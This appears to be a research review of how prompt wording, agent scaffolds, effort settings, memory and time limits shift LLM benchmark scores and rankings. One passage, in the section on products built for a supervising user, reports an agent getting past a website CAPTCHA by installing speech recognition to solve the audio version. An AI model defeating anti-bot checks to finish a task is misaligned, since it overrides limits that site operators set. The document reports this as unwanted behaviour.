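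*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, October 2026) fills some of these gaps. It tested six optimisers on eight models, mostly recent ones, with three runs of each combination. The models had to solve 559 chess puzzles, and the starting prompt was "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move."

Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved the most, from 26.3% to 33.9% with the SIMBA optimiser. SIMBA runs the same puzzles several times, compares the successes with the failures, and adds rules or worked examples to the prompt. Flash Lite started behind GPT-5.6 Luna (31.7%) and Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor (31.9%). No optimiser improved Luna's average, and the best result for Muse Spark was 32.7%.

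Flash Lite's gain is unlikely to be luck, because four of the six optimisers raised its score by at least 6 points. Its 1.1-point lead over Muse Spark is less certain, because scores vary by about that much between runs. Three other models also had statistically significant gains, but of only about 2 points each, and the remaining four had no significant gain.

Flash Lite wrote an average of 14 tokens per answer with the original prompt, while Luna wrote about 1,500 and Muse Spark more than 8,000. This fits the earlier finding that a better prompt helps less when a model already reasons at length. But answer length can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave very short answers and didn't improve significantly.

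Lesort and colleagues then tried the optimised prompts on other models. The prompt tuned for Flash Lite lowered the scores of five of the seven others. An evaluator who develops a prompt with one model and uses it for every model could therefore favour that model without meaning to.

The higher puzzle scores from the tuned prompt also didn't clearly carry over to the closely related task of playing chess games. Against a strong chess program, Flash Lite's average loss per move fell only from 56 to 53 hundredths of a pawn, which was not statistically significant.

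### When the scoring is at fault

A prompt can also change the form of an answer without changing its content. If the scoring software doesn't recognize the new form, the model looks sensitive to wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this accounts for much of the sensitivity reported in earlier research.

One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice tests, the traditional method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options and ignored any answer it wrote. In the alternative method, another language model judged whether the written answer matched the correct one.

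On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's scores ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template under the traditional scoring method. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when a model judged the answers.

Rankings also became more stable. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates rank the models in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. For the four open models, the average correlation between templates was as follows.

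| Benchmark | Comparing probabilities | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Scoring therefore explains most of the instability on ARC-Challenge, but rankings on GPQA-Diamond still differed considerably, with a correlation of 0.50. For mathematics, software that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the model judge's.

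Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found a similar fault in their own software. When they asked five small models to reason step by step on ARC-Challenge, accuracy appeared to fall from 71–90% to 10–20%. Their scorer looked for the answer letter at the start of the response or of its last line, and often missed it in the longer answers. Changing only the scorer recovered most of the lost accuracy.

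The problem is still common in tests of open models. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, tested 12 of them on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 setups of the kind evaluators use in practice. Gemma4-31b scored from 31% to 89%, depending on the setup. Four models came first in at least one setup, but two of them did so only once each, by one and three questions. The other two came first in the remaining 24 setups, usually by about 100 questions or more.

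Parupudi also found that the average model answered 60% of the questions correctly in every order of the options, 40% in every prompt format, and 31% under every scoring method. Scoring had the largest effect, but part of that effect may come from the prompts, which also differed in the setups that compared probabilities. The effect of format may include some scoring errors, because software had to find each answer in the model's text.

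### Models that reason before they answer

The best evidence that prompts now matter less comes from reasoning models on self-contained questions. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss at high reasoning effort, the model's scores on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 questions. Repeated runs of a single implementation varied by about as much. However, a real difference of a few points could easily go unnoticed in a test that small.

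*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the admission test for American law schools, using three very different prompts. One asked only for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert instructor and work through every option, and the third told it to reply with only a letter.

| Model | Simple question | Expert role and method | Letter only |
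|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |

None of the eight models showed a significant difference between the prompts. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku also showed that any difference was smaller than two points. Both models had near-perfect scores, so a better prompt could have raised them only slightly, though a worse one could still have lowered them. For the two smallest models, the results varied too much to rule out a two-point difference.

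This is probably because a reasoning model told to reply with only a letter can still think before answering. Most of the gain for Aali and colleagues came from instructing models to think first, which reasoning models now do by default.

Ku's results also show that a small test can easily suggest a prompt effect that isn't there. On a separate set of 77 questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the table scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with the three prompts. The apparent 17-point gain from asking for a single letter was statistically significant, but on the larger set the same prompt scored slightly lower than the simple question.

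### What remains sensitive

Small models are still sensitive to prompts, especially on short classification tasks. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and moved the instruction away from the text it referred to. On two benchmarks that involve classifying short texts by topic or sentiment, this lowered every model's accuracy, by 6 to 47 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on news topics fell from 74.7% to 27.6%. On two benchmarks with longer reasoning questions, the same change had no consistent effect.

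They suggest that when a short text is separated from its instruction, it may be unclear whether the model should classify the text or continue it, but they didn't test this explanation. Either position is a natural choice, and evaluators seldom report which one they used. Among ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable link between a model's size and how much its score varied across prompts.

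Larger models have more trouble when the question itself is untidy. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers, and tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal thinking, and six open models. The table shows how far accuracy fell under the most damaging change of each type, averaged over the benchmarks.

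| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, missing words or altered spacing | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
| Added context, such as a persona or emotional phrase | 1.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Paraphrasing | 0.4 points | 5.7 points |

These figures are somewhat larger than the typical effect, because each is the worst of several results. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2%.

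This does not necessarily contradict Ku's finding that GPT-5 barely responded to changes in the prompt. Ku let the model think and changed only the instructions around each question, whereas Romanou and colleagues kept its thinking to a minimum and altered the question itself. More reasoning may not solve the problem of sensitivity to altered questions. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, the average drop from three kinds of word-level damage shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

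People make typing mistakes and leave words out, so these drops are another reason why scores on clean benchmark questions can overstate how well models will perform for users. The drops are also larger for some models than for others. A single type of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, although that figure includes swaps between models with almost equal scores.

Accuracy on individual questions can also change a lot while the average stays stable. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues asked GPT-4o each GPQA-Diamond question 100 times with "please" and 100 times with "I order you". GPT-4o answered some questions correctly up to 60 percentage points more often with "please", and others more often with "I order you" by a similar margin. These differences cancelled out over the whole benchmark.

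A prompt's effect on a single task matters more to a company with a narrow product than to someone comparing general-purpose models. If the company's software uses a model for the same small task thousands of times a day, the prompt's gains and losses can't average out across a broad mix of questions, so the company needs to test several prompts on that task.

Agents are also more sensitive to prompts than models that answer self-contained questions. Epoch AI finds that changing the prompt can still have a large effect on agentic tests.

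## How far agent scaffolds change scores and rankings

An agent's prompt is only one part of its scaffold, and estimates of the whole scaffold's effect vary widely. In some studies, changing the scaffold moved a model's score by more than 20 percentage points, while in others it changed the score about as much as rerunning the same scaffold did.

### What happens in one step

The simplest common scaffold is ReAct, whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails one of its tests. Each step has three parts:

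1. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, a description of the tools, the task, and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model reasons about the problem and requests an action, such as opening the faulty file.
3. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the record.

The cycle repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit.

Triframe, a scaffold that METR developed, makes at least five calls to the model per step, where ReAct makes one. According to a February 2026 comparison by METR, one copy of the model first suggests a strategy. Several copies then propose actions, several more rate the proposals, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one.

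Claude Code has a simple main loop, but the model can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Its prompt is far more elaborate than ReAct's and tells the model to keep a to-do list for long tasks. Codex is closer to ReAct but has a longer prompt and a better tool for editing files.

Even scaffolds with similar loops send the model very different amounts of text. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that the system prompt and tool descriptions sent with every step total about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code. When the record of a long task exceeds the model's context window, Claude Code and OpenCode condense it and continue, while mini-SWE-agent ends the attempt.

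### Studies that found large effects

Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved the SWE-bench Verified scores of two 2025 models, GPT-5's by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential part of how an evaluator sets up an agent benchmark, especially for weaker models.

Public leaderboards show even wider gaps. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, compares entries for the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's Gemini CLI and 80.2% in a scaffold called TongAgents. However, different teams submitted these entries, and some may have tuned their scaffolds to the benchmark.

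*EverydayBench* (2026) compared agent scaffolds more directly on 77 everyday digital tasks, such as looking up facts and making plans. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 25 of them in Codex, 17 in Goose, 16 in Pi and 10 in Qwen Code.

*Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader range of tasks. It uses data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which publishes agents' accuracy and cost on several benchmarks. HAL typically tests models in a scaffold made for the benchmark and in a general one, where the model takes every action by writing Python code. In the most extreme cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy as the general one at about a hundredth of the cost.

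Rankings also changed, by an amount that varied across benchmarks. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the ranking mostly held. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, Kendall's tau between two scaffolds was only 0.17, so two models had about a 58% chance of keeping the same order. On CORE-Bench Hard, the rankings under the benchmark's own scaffold and Claude Code were negatively correlated, but this result probably rests on only a few models, since the Claude Code runs there used Anthropic's models. Gundlach and colleagues write that most benchmarks showed "substantial reordering", but they write in their appendix that most pairs of scaffolds preserved the ranking "moderately well".

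A regression that predicted scores from the benchmark and the cost of the run had an adjusted R² of 0.519, so these two factors explained about half of the variation in scores. Adding the identity of the scaffold to the regression improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

That comparison has two weaknesses. Most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the regression can fit each scaffold's effect to that benchmark's results, but it uses a single effect for each model across all benchmarks. If a model is good at coding and poor at browsing, that effect is only an average. Stronger models also tend to cost more, so controlling for cost may remove part of their advantage.

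Starace avoided some of these problems by running an experiment in which five models attempted 139 GAIA questions up to three times each in three scaffolds. One scaffold was ReAct, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made the model write a plan before it could use any tools. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold. It leaves out attempts that failed because of a technical fault affecting Anthropic's models.

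| Model | Gap on easier questions | Gap on harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. That was true of the Claude models on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

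The size of Opus's gap is uncertain. The technical fault mainly affected the two more structured scaffolds, and counting the affected attempts as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, Opus gained about the same amount from each structured scaffold, so the tools may explain much of the difference from ReAct. Starace also turned reasoning off for every model, although people would normally turn it on for difficult tasks.

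### Studies that found small effects

METR mostly uses ReAct and Triframe to measure a model's "time horizon", which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. Sceptics suspected that commercial coding products would give better results, so METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its earlier measurements of Opus in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

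To see how much chance could affect the comparison, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. These percentages don't measure how large the true gap could be. METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, and found that raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result.

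In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. The scaffolds had similar success rates but differed in how many tokens they used.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tasks solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
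| OpenHands | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but part of this gap may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. Goose's figure for Qwen works out to about 750 tokens per turn, which is very low for an agent that normally resends its instructions and history each turn. Goose reports only a total, which may omit some of the repeated text. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust but list differences in token accounting among its likely causes.

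Liu and Han's study has the strongest design because they measured how much scores change when the same setup is run again. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, and repeated the run for every model in at least one scaffold. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

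Every pair of scaffolds was also compared on four of the models, using a larger set of 445 tasks. In 8 of the 12 comparisons, the results ruled out a difference of more than five points. No scaffold was consistently best.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found similarly small gaps between scaffolds for two of three open-weight models. The best and worst of three scaffolds were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Across all the runs, the task explained 32% of the variation in whether an agent succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. However, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks with every scaffold, so a better scaffold could not have raised their scores much.

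### Why the studies disagree

A scaffold's measured effect depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that many of their results are relative to HAL's general scaffold, and that the same specialised scaffolds would look far better against a baseline without tools. METR used a stronger baseline, comparing each product with what appeared to be the better of its own two scaffolds for that model. Its preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

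An incomplete adapter between a scaffold and a benchmark can also make the scaffold look badly designed. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one.

Many of the studies are also too small to settle the question either way. Vats and Golev's largest gap, 8 points for MiniMax, is a difference of four tasks out of 50. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 18 points, so their results don't rule out a large effect. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

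Larger tests can also mislead if evaluators run them only once. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. An evaluator who had done only the second run would have reported a scaffold effect.

How much a scaffold changes scores depends on the task. Current models can fix most software bugs with only a command line, so extra tools add little. A scaffold helps more when the model can see only a small part of its work. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context and compared two versions of one scaffold on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The model solved 43 tasks with the weaker version and 72 with the better one. With a much larger context window, the two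 versions had similar results. Open-ended work also leaves more room for a scaffold to improve results, as in Fulcrum's experiment with agents that stopped too early.

Separating cost from accuracy resolves some of the disagreement. Gundlach and colleagues' 100-fold figure concerns the cost of reaching a given accuracy, and their regression also adjusts for cost. Dan and colleagues' 0.3% concerns only whether the agent solved the task. The scaffold also affected token use in their data. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

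Scaffolds can differ less in cost than in token use, because companies charge less for text that the model has recently processed. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for GLM-5.3-Flash. That model solved a task for 1.36 yuan in OpenCode and 4.28 yuan in Claude Code, and the extra spending brought no detectable improvement.

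### Products designed for a person at the keyboard

METR gives another reason Claude Code and Codex did not win its comparison. People usually supervise these products as they work, but METR ran them unsupervised. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex addressed a nonexistent user, for example by offering to save its changes. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of a four-step plan before it identified its solution as poor, and it submitted the solution anyway. A user supervising the run might have told it to try another approach.

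Automated tests can underestimate what a product does for its customers. They can also reward behaviour that a company wouldn't want. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. In three scaffolds, the model stopped and asked the user to solve it. Two ended the run there, with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, automatically prompted the model to continue. GPT-6 Astra then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the puzzle and got full marks.

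### Why a scaffold suits one model and not another

The choice of scaffold can matter little on average but a lot for a particular model. *When Agents Fail* (2026) ran four models in four scaffolds on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, with four runs of each. The best two scaffolds had average scores 1.3 points apart across the models, but MiniMax's model scored 18 points higher in the OpenCode scaffold than in DeepAgents.

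Li and colleagues found that such differences can reverse the ranking of two leading models. They tested five models in four general scaffolds, and also tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, each in its developer's own scaffold. The table shows those two models' results on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
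| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| Pi | 30.2% | 60.3% |
| Claude Code | 49.2% | – |
| Codex | – | 55.6% |

Each score comes from a single run. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be luck, but GPT-6 Astra's 30-point lead in Pi and the 38-point change in the gap between the two models from OpenHands to Pi are both too large for that. The scaffold clearly affects how the models compare.

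Records of individual runs suggest how scaffolds change scores. In one task, Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image, and it started an image editor with a command that left the program waiting indefinitely for input. Pi sets no time limit on commands by default, so the model received no further output and the run failed after 40 minutes. In openJiuwen, the same mistake produced a timeout message after five minutes. Kimi K3 then identified the problem, found that the editor had already saved the image, and passed the task.

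GPT-6 Astra had less trouble with Pi because it set its own time limits on more than half of its commands. It did better in Pi than in any other scaffold on two of the three benchmarks. Kimi K3 often tried to edit files in OpenHands without supplying the new text. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failed action, and it ended 48 of Kimi K3's runs this way. Kimi K3 avoided the mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

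Liu and Han traced one of their largest effects to a similar detail. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. When an answer reached the maximum length, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Answers reached the limit in 34 of the OpenCode attempts, and 33 of those attempts failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks seemed to help, though the improvement was not statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, so evaluators who each tested only one of these models could have reached opposite conclusions about OpenCode.

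The same pattern appears outside coding. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether agents followed a bank's rules in 156 cases. Qwen3.8-flash-next had the highest compliance rate of four models (93.6%) in a scaffold that included a reviewer, and the lowest (82.1%) in one where it had to search for the policy. The scaffold made no detectable difference for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Models next to each other in the rankings differed so little that their order could be due to chance.

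### Models trained in their makers' scaffolds

Some developers deliberately create a good fit between model and scaffold, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2. OpenAI does something similar with Codex. Gabriel Chua, an engineer at OpenAI, writes that "Codex models are trained in the presence of the harness" and that OpenAI also shapes the scaffold around how the model plans, uses tools and recovers from failure (quoted in Willison, 2026). In an interview with Turing Post, Michael Bolin, who leads the open-source part of Codex, describes engineers and researchers developing the agent together.

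Fine-tuning can specialise a model to one scaffold. Thangarajah (2026), in *DCAS*, found that open models fine-tuned on records of agents working in OpenHands did well there but much worse in other scaffolds. The same models without that training didn't show this gap. Liu and Han put the loss in other scaffolds at up to 29 points.

*CoTrace* (2026) alternated between improving a scaffold and training a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to use it. Together, the scaffold and model went from solving 78 of 102 tasks to 88, with four of the extra tasks coming from changes to the scaffold and six from training. The trained model did better in the scaffold that had produced its training examples and worse in mismatched ones. Training on many more examples from discarded versions of the scaffold produced no improvement that passed the researchers' checks.

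Li and colleagues cite another experiment, Polar, in which reinforcement learning raised a model's score by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the scaffold made by the model's developer, and by 22.6 points in Codex. The model may already have been adapted to Qwen Code, which would have left more room for improvement in Codex.

For the leading commercial models, the evidence that a model does better in its own developer's scaffold is weaker. Claude Code gave Claude Opus 5 its best score on two of Li and colleagues' three benchmarks, but OpenHands did better on the third. Codex was never the best scaffold for GPT-6 Astra. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored about two points higher in Claude Code on their larger set of tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Claude Code gave no advantage on the hardest tasks. METR's result for Codex is less conclusive because it used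 GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version made for that scaffold.

One possible explanation is that large developers train their models in many scaffolds, which would make the models less dependent on any one. Outsiders can't check this because developers don't publish the full details of their training.

Joint training makes it harder to define a neutral comparison. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, tests every model in Terminus-2 instead of the developers' own scaffolds "to ensure a fair comparison", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) says the Terminal-Bench team built Terminus-2 as a minimal scaffold and a "neutral testbed". Every model in such a test gets the same tools, but some have been trained much more on similar ones, so the score depends partly on how well a model's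 skills carry over to an unfamiliar scaffold. A firm that plans to build its own agent needs to know how well they carry over, but a customer choosing between Codex and Claude Code doesn't.

Testing each model in its maker's scaffold suits that customer better, but the scores then reflect the scaffolds as well as the models. Listing only the best scaffold for each model, as Epoch AI does on its Terminal-Bench leaderboard, favors models that more teams have submitted, because they get more chances at a high score through tuning and luck.

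Evaluators can learn more by running every model in both a shared scaffold and its maker's own. If the models rank in the same order in both, the choice of scaffold matters less to a buyer. In Li and colleagues' results on Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by four tasks when each model uses its maker's scaffold, but Claude Opus 5 leads by five when both use OpenHands. With 63 tasks and one run of each, neither lead is a good reason to choose one model over the other.

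## How far thinking budgets, hardware and hosting change scores

Agent leaderboards usually list the scaffold beside each score. Few list how much memory the agent's computer had or whose servers ran the model. When they list the reasoning effort, readers can easily overlook it.

### The level in the ranking and the level people get

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in November, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and the article compares rival models "at their top effort settings". Developers who don't change the effort setting often get a lower one.

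Artificial Analysis has also tested the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, at five effort levels.

| Effort | Index score | Minutes per task | Output tokens for the whole index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 10.3 million |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 6.6 | 18.2 million |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 25.6 million |
| Xhigh | 55 | 9.4 | 32.3 million |
| Max | 57 | 19.2 | 54.3 million |

The ranking lists a score of 57, but the score at the default effort setting is 52. That 5-point difference is as large as GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement over GPT-6 Astra, so on this index the effort setting can matter as much as a new model version.

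Each extra point also takes more tokens at higher effort. Going from low to medium gains 9 points for 1.8 times as many tokens, while going from medium to max gains 5 points for three times as many. The average task costs $1.42 at low effort and $6.24 at max, according to Artificial Analysis. The model starts its answer after about 6 seconds at medium and more than three minutes at max, a wait few people would put up with in a chat.

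When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of the index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. All three ran at max effort but default to medium. Testing every model at its top setting is consistent, but the order might be different at the defaults, because lowering effort reduces some models' scores more than others'. On an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Claude Fable 5.1 at 58 on low effort and 66 on max, a range of 8 points. The range for GPT-6 Astra was 14 points, although the two versions contain different tests. Fable 5.1 scored 65 at xhigh for $2.72 per task, so the one-point gain at max cost another $1.04 per task, or 38% more.

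Claude Fable 5.2 earned its leading score of 65 at max effort too. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the average task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54. The model's default effort setting is high, which Anthropic tells developers already provides most of the gain in capability. Anthropic recommends reserving max for measuring the model's ceiling and for rare tasks where time and tokens don't matter.

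A model can still beat its competitors at its default setting. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports results from AA-Briefcase, a test of office work such as analysing spreadsheets. Claude Opus 5 took the top three places with its max, xhigh and high settings. High is the default, so customers who didn't change the setting got better results than they would have from any other model in the comparison.

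Choosing the thinking level with the same name for every model isn't enough to make the comparison fair. Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5's levels are calibrated differently from Claude Sonnet 5's, so "medium" produces a different amount of thinking even within one product line. Comparing scores at a similar cost is more useful. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task.

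App users can often change the level. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* explains that the menu in the Claude apps marks one level as "Default" for each model. Higher levels use up a subscriber's allowance faster, so subscribers have a reason to stay with the default. Few ChatGPT users chose a reasoning model when they had to pick it from a menu. On company plans, an administrator may have set the starting level for new chats.

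### Interfaces that keep the model's reasoning

The effect of reasoning effort on scores can depend on the interface between the model and the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that an agent has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

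| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: total cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

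Lowering the effort from max to low cut the score by 45 points in the Standard scaffold but by less than one point in the Provider Adapter. Even with effort set to "none", the adapter scored well above the best Standard result. A model that has only its notes, and not its earlier reasoning, probably has to work out parts of the game again, so extra thinking on each move helps it more. The adapter's scores are also so close to 100% that more effort could hardly have raised them.

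Lower effort on this test gave worse results and didn't save money. Max was the cheapest setting in both scaffolds, possibly because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer moves to finish it.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores, so readers can see how a model does in a shared scaffold and with its developer's own features.

These results also make other reported interface effects more credible. OpenAI and MiniMax report gains of up to 3% and 23 points, respectively, from their own interfaces, but both companies want customers to switch to them. ARC Prize, which is independent of OpenAI, found a 37-point gap between its best scores in the two scaffolds. Missing features are one reason to expect such gaps. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic supports only some of its features through its version of the common format.

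### Memory limits

The processing power and memory available to an agent can also affect its score. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of each for every task. When Anthropic ran the benchmark on its own cluster, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of machine errors.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the problem to how the cluster enforced the recommendations. Each agent works in a container, an isolated environment with a guaranteed amount of memory and a memory limit at which the system shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard used a service that let containers exceed the recommended amount temporarily.

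In an experiment published in February 2026, Anthropic ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from the recommended amount to no cap. The Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks stayed the same.

| Resource limit | Runs that failed because of the machine | Score compared with the strictest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within chance |
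| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes. Machine failures fell by 3.7 points, but the score didn't clearly rise, because most of the agents that had crashed weren't heading toward a correct solution.

Beyond that point, the extra resources made the tasks easier. Machine failures fell by another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the gain. Agents could now install large packages, start resource-intensive subprocesses and run tests that needed a lot of memory.

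In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models first install the usual Python packages for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The memory limit therefore affects whether the task favors economical methods or good use of heavy tools.

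Differences in computing resources could change which of two models scores higher, but the experiment doesn't show how often. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for several Claude models but varied in size, and it didn't test other companies' models rigorously. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with 10 attempts each, raising the available memory to five times the baseline raised the score by only 1.54 points, since those problems need fewer resources.

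Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guaranteed amount and the shutdown limit separately, and set them close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. Until evaluators document and match these settings, it advises scepticism about leads under 3 points on agent leaderboards.

### Time limits

A time limit can make a scaffold look worse than it is. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found that switching from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The gap closed with a larger budget for each task, so the paper attributes it to elapsed time rather than the agent's ability. Some of the large scaffold effects in other studies may have the same cause, if the slower scaffold ran out of time.

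Slow replies from the hosting service also count against the time limit. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured the effect. Developers can avoid this by reserving machines for their own tests, but outside evaluators can't easily do the same.

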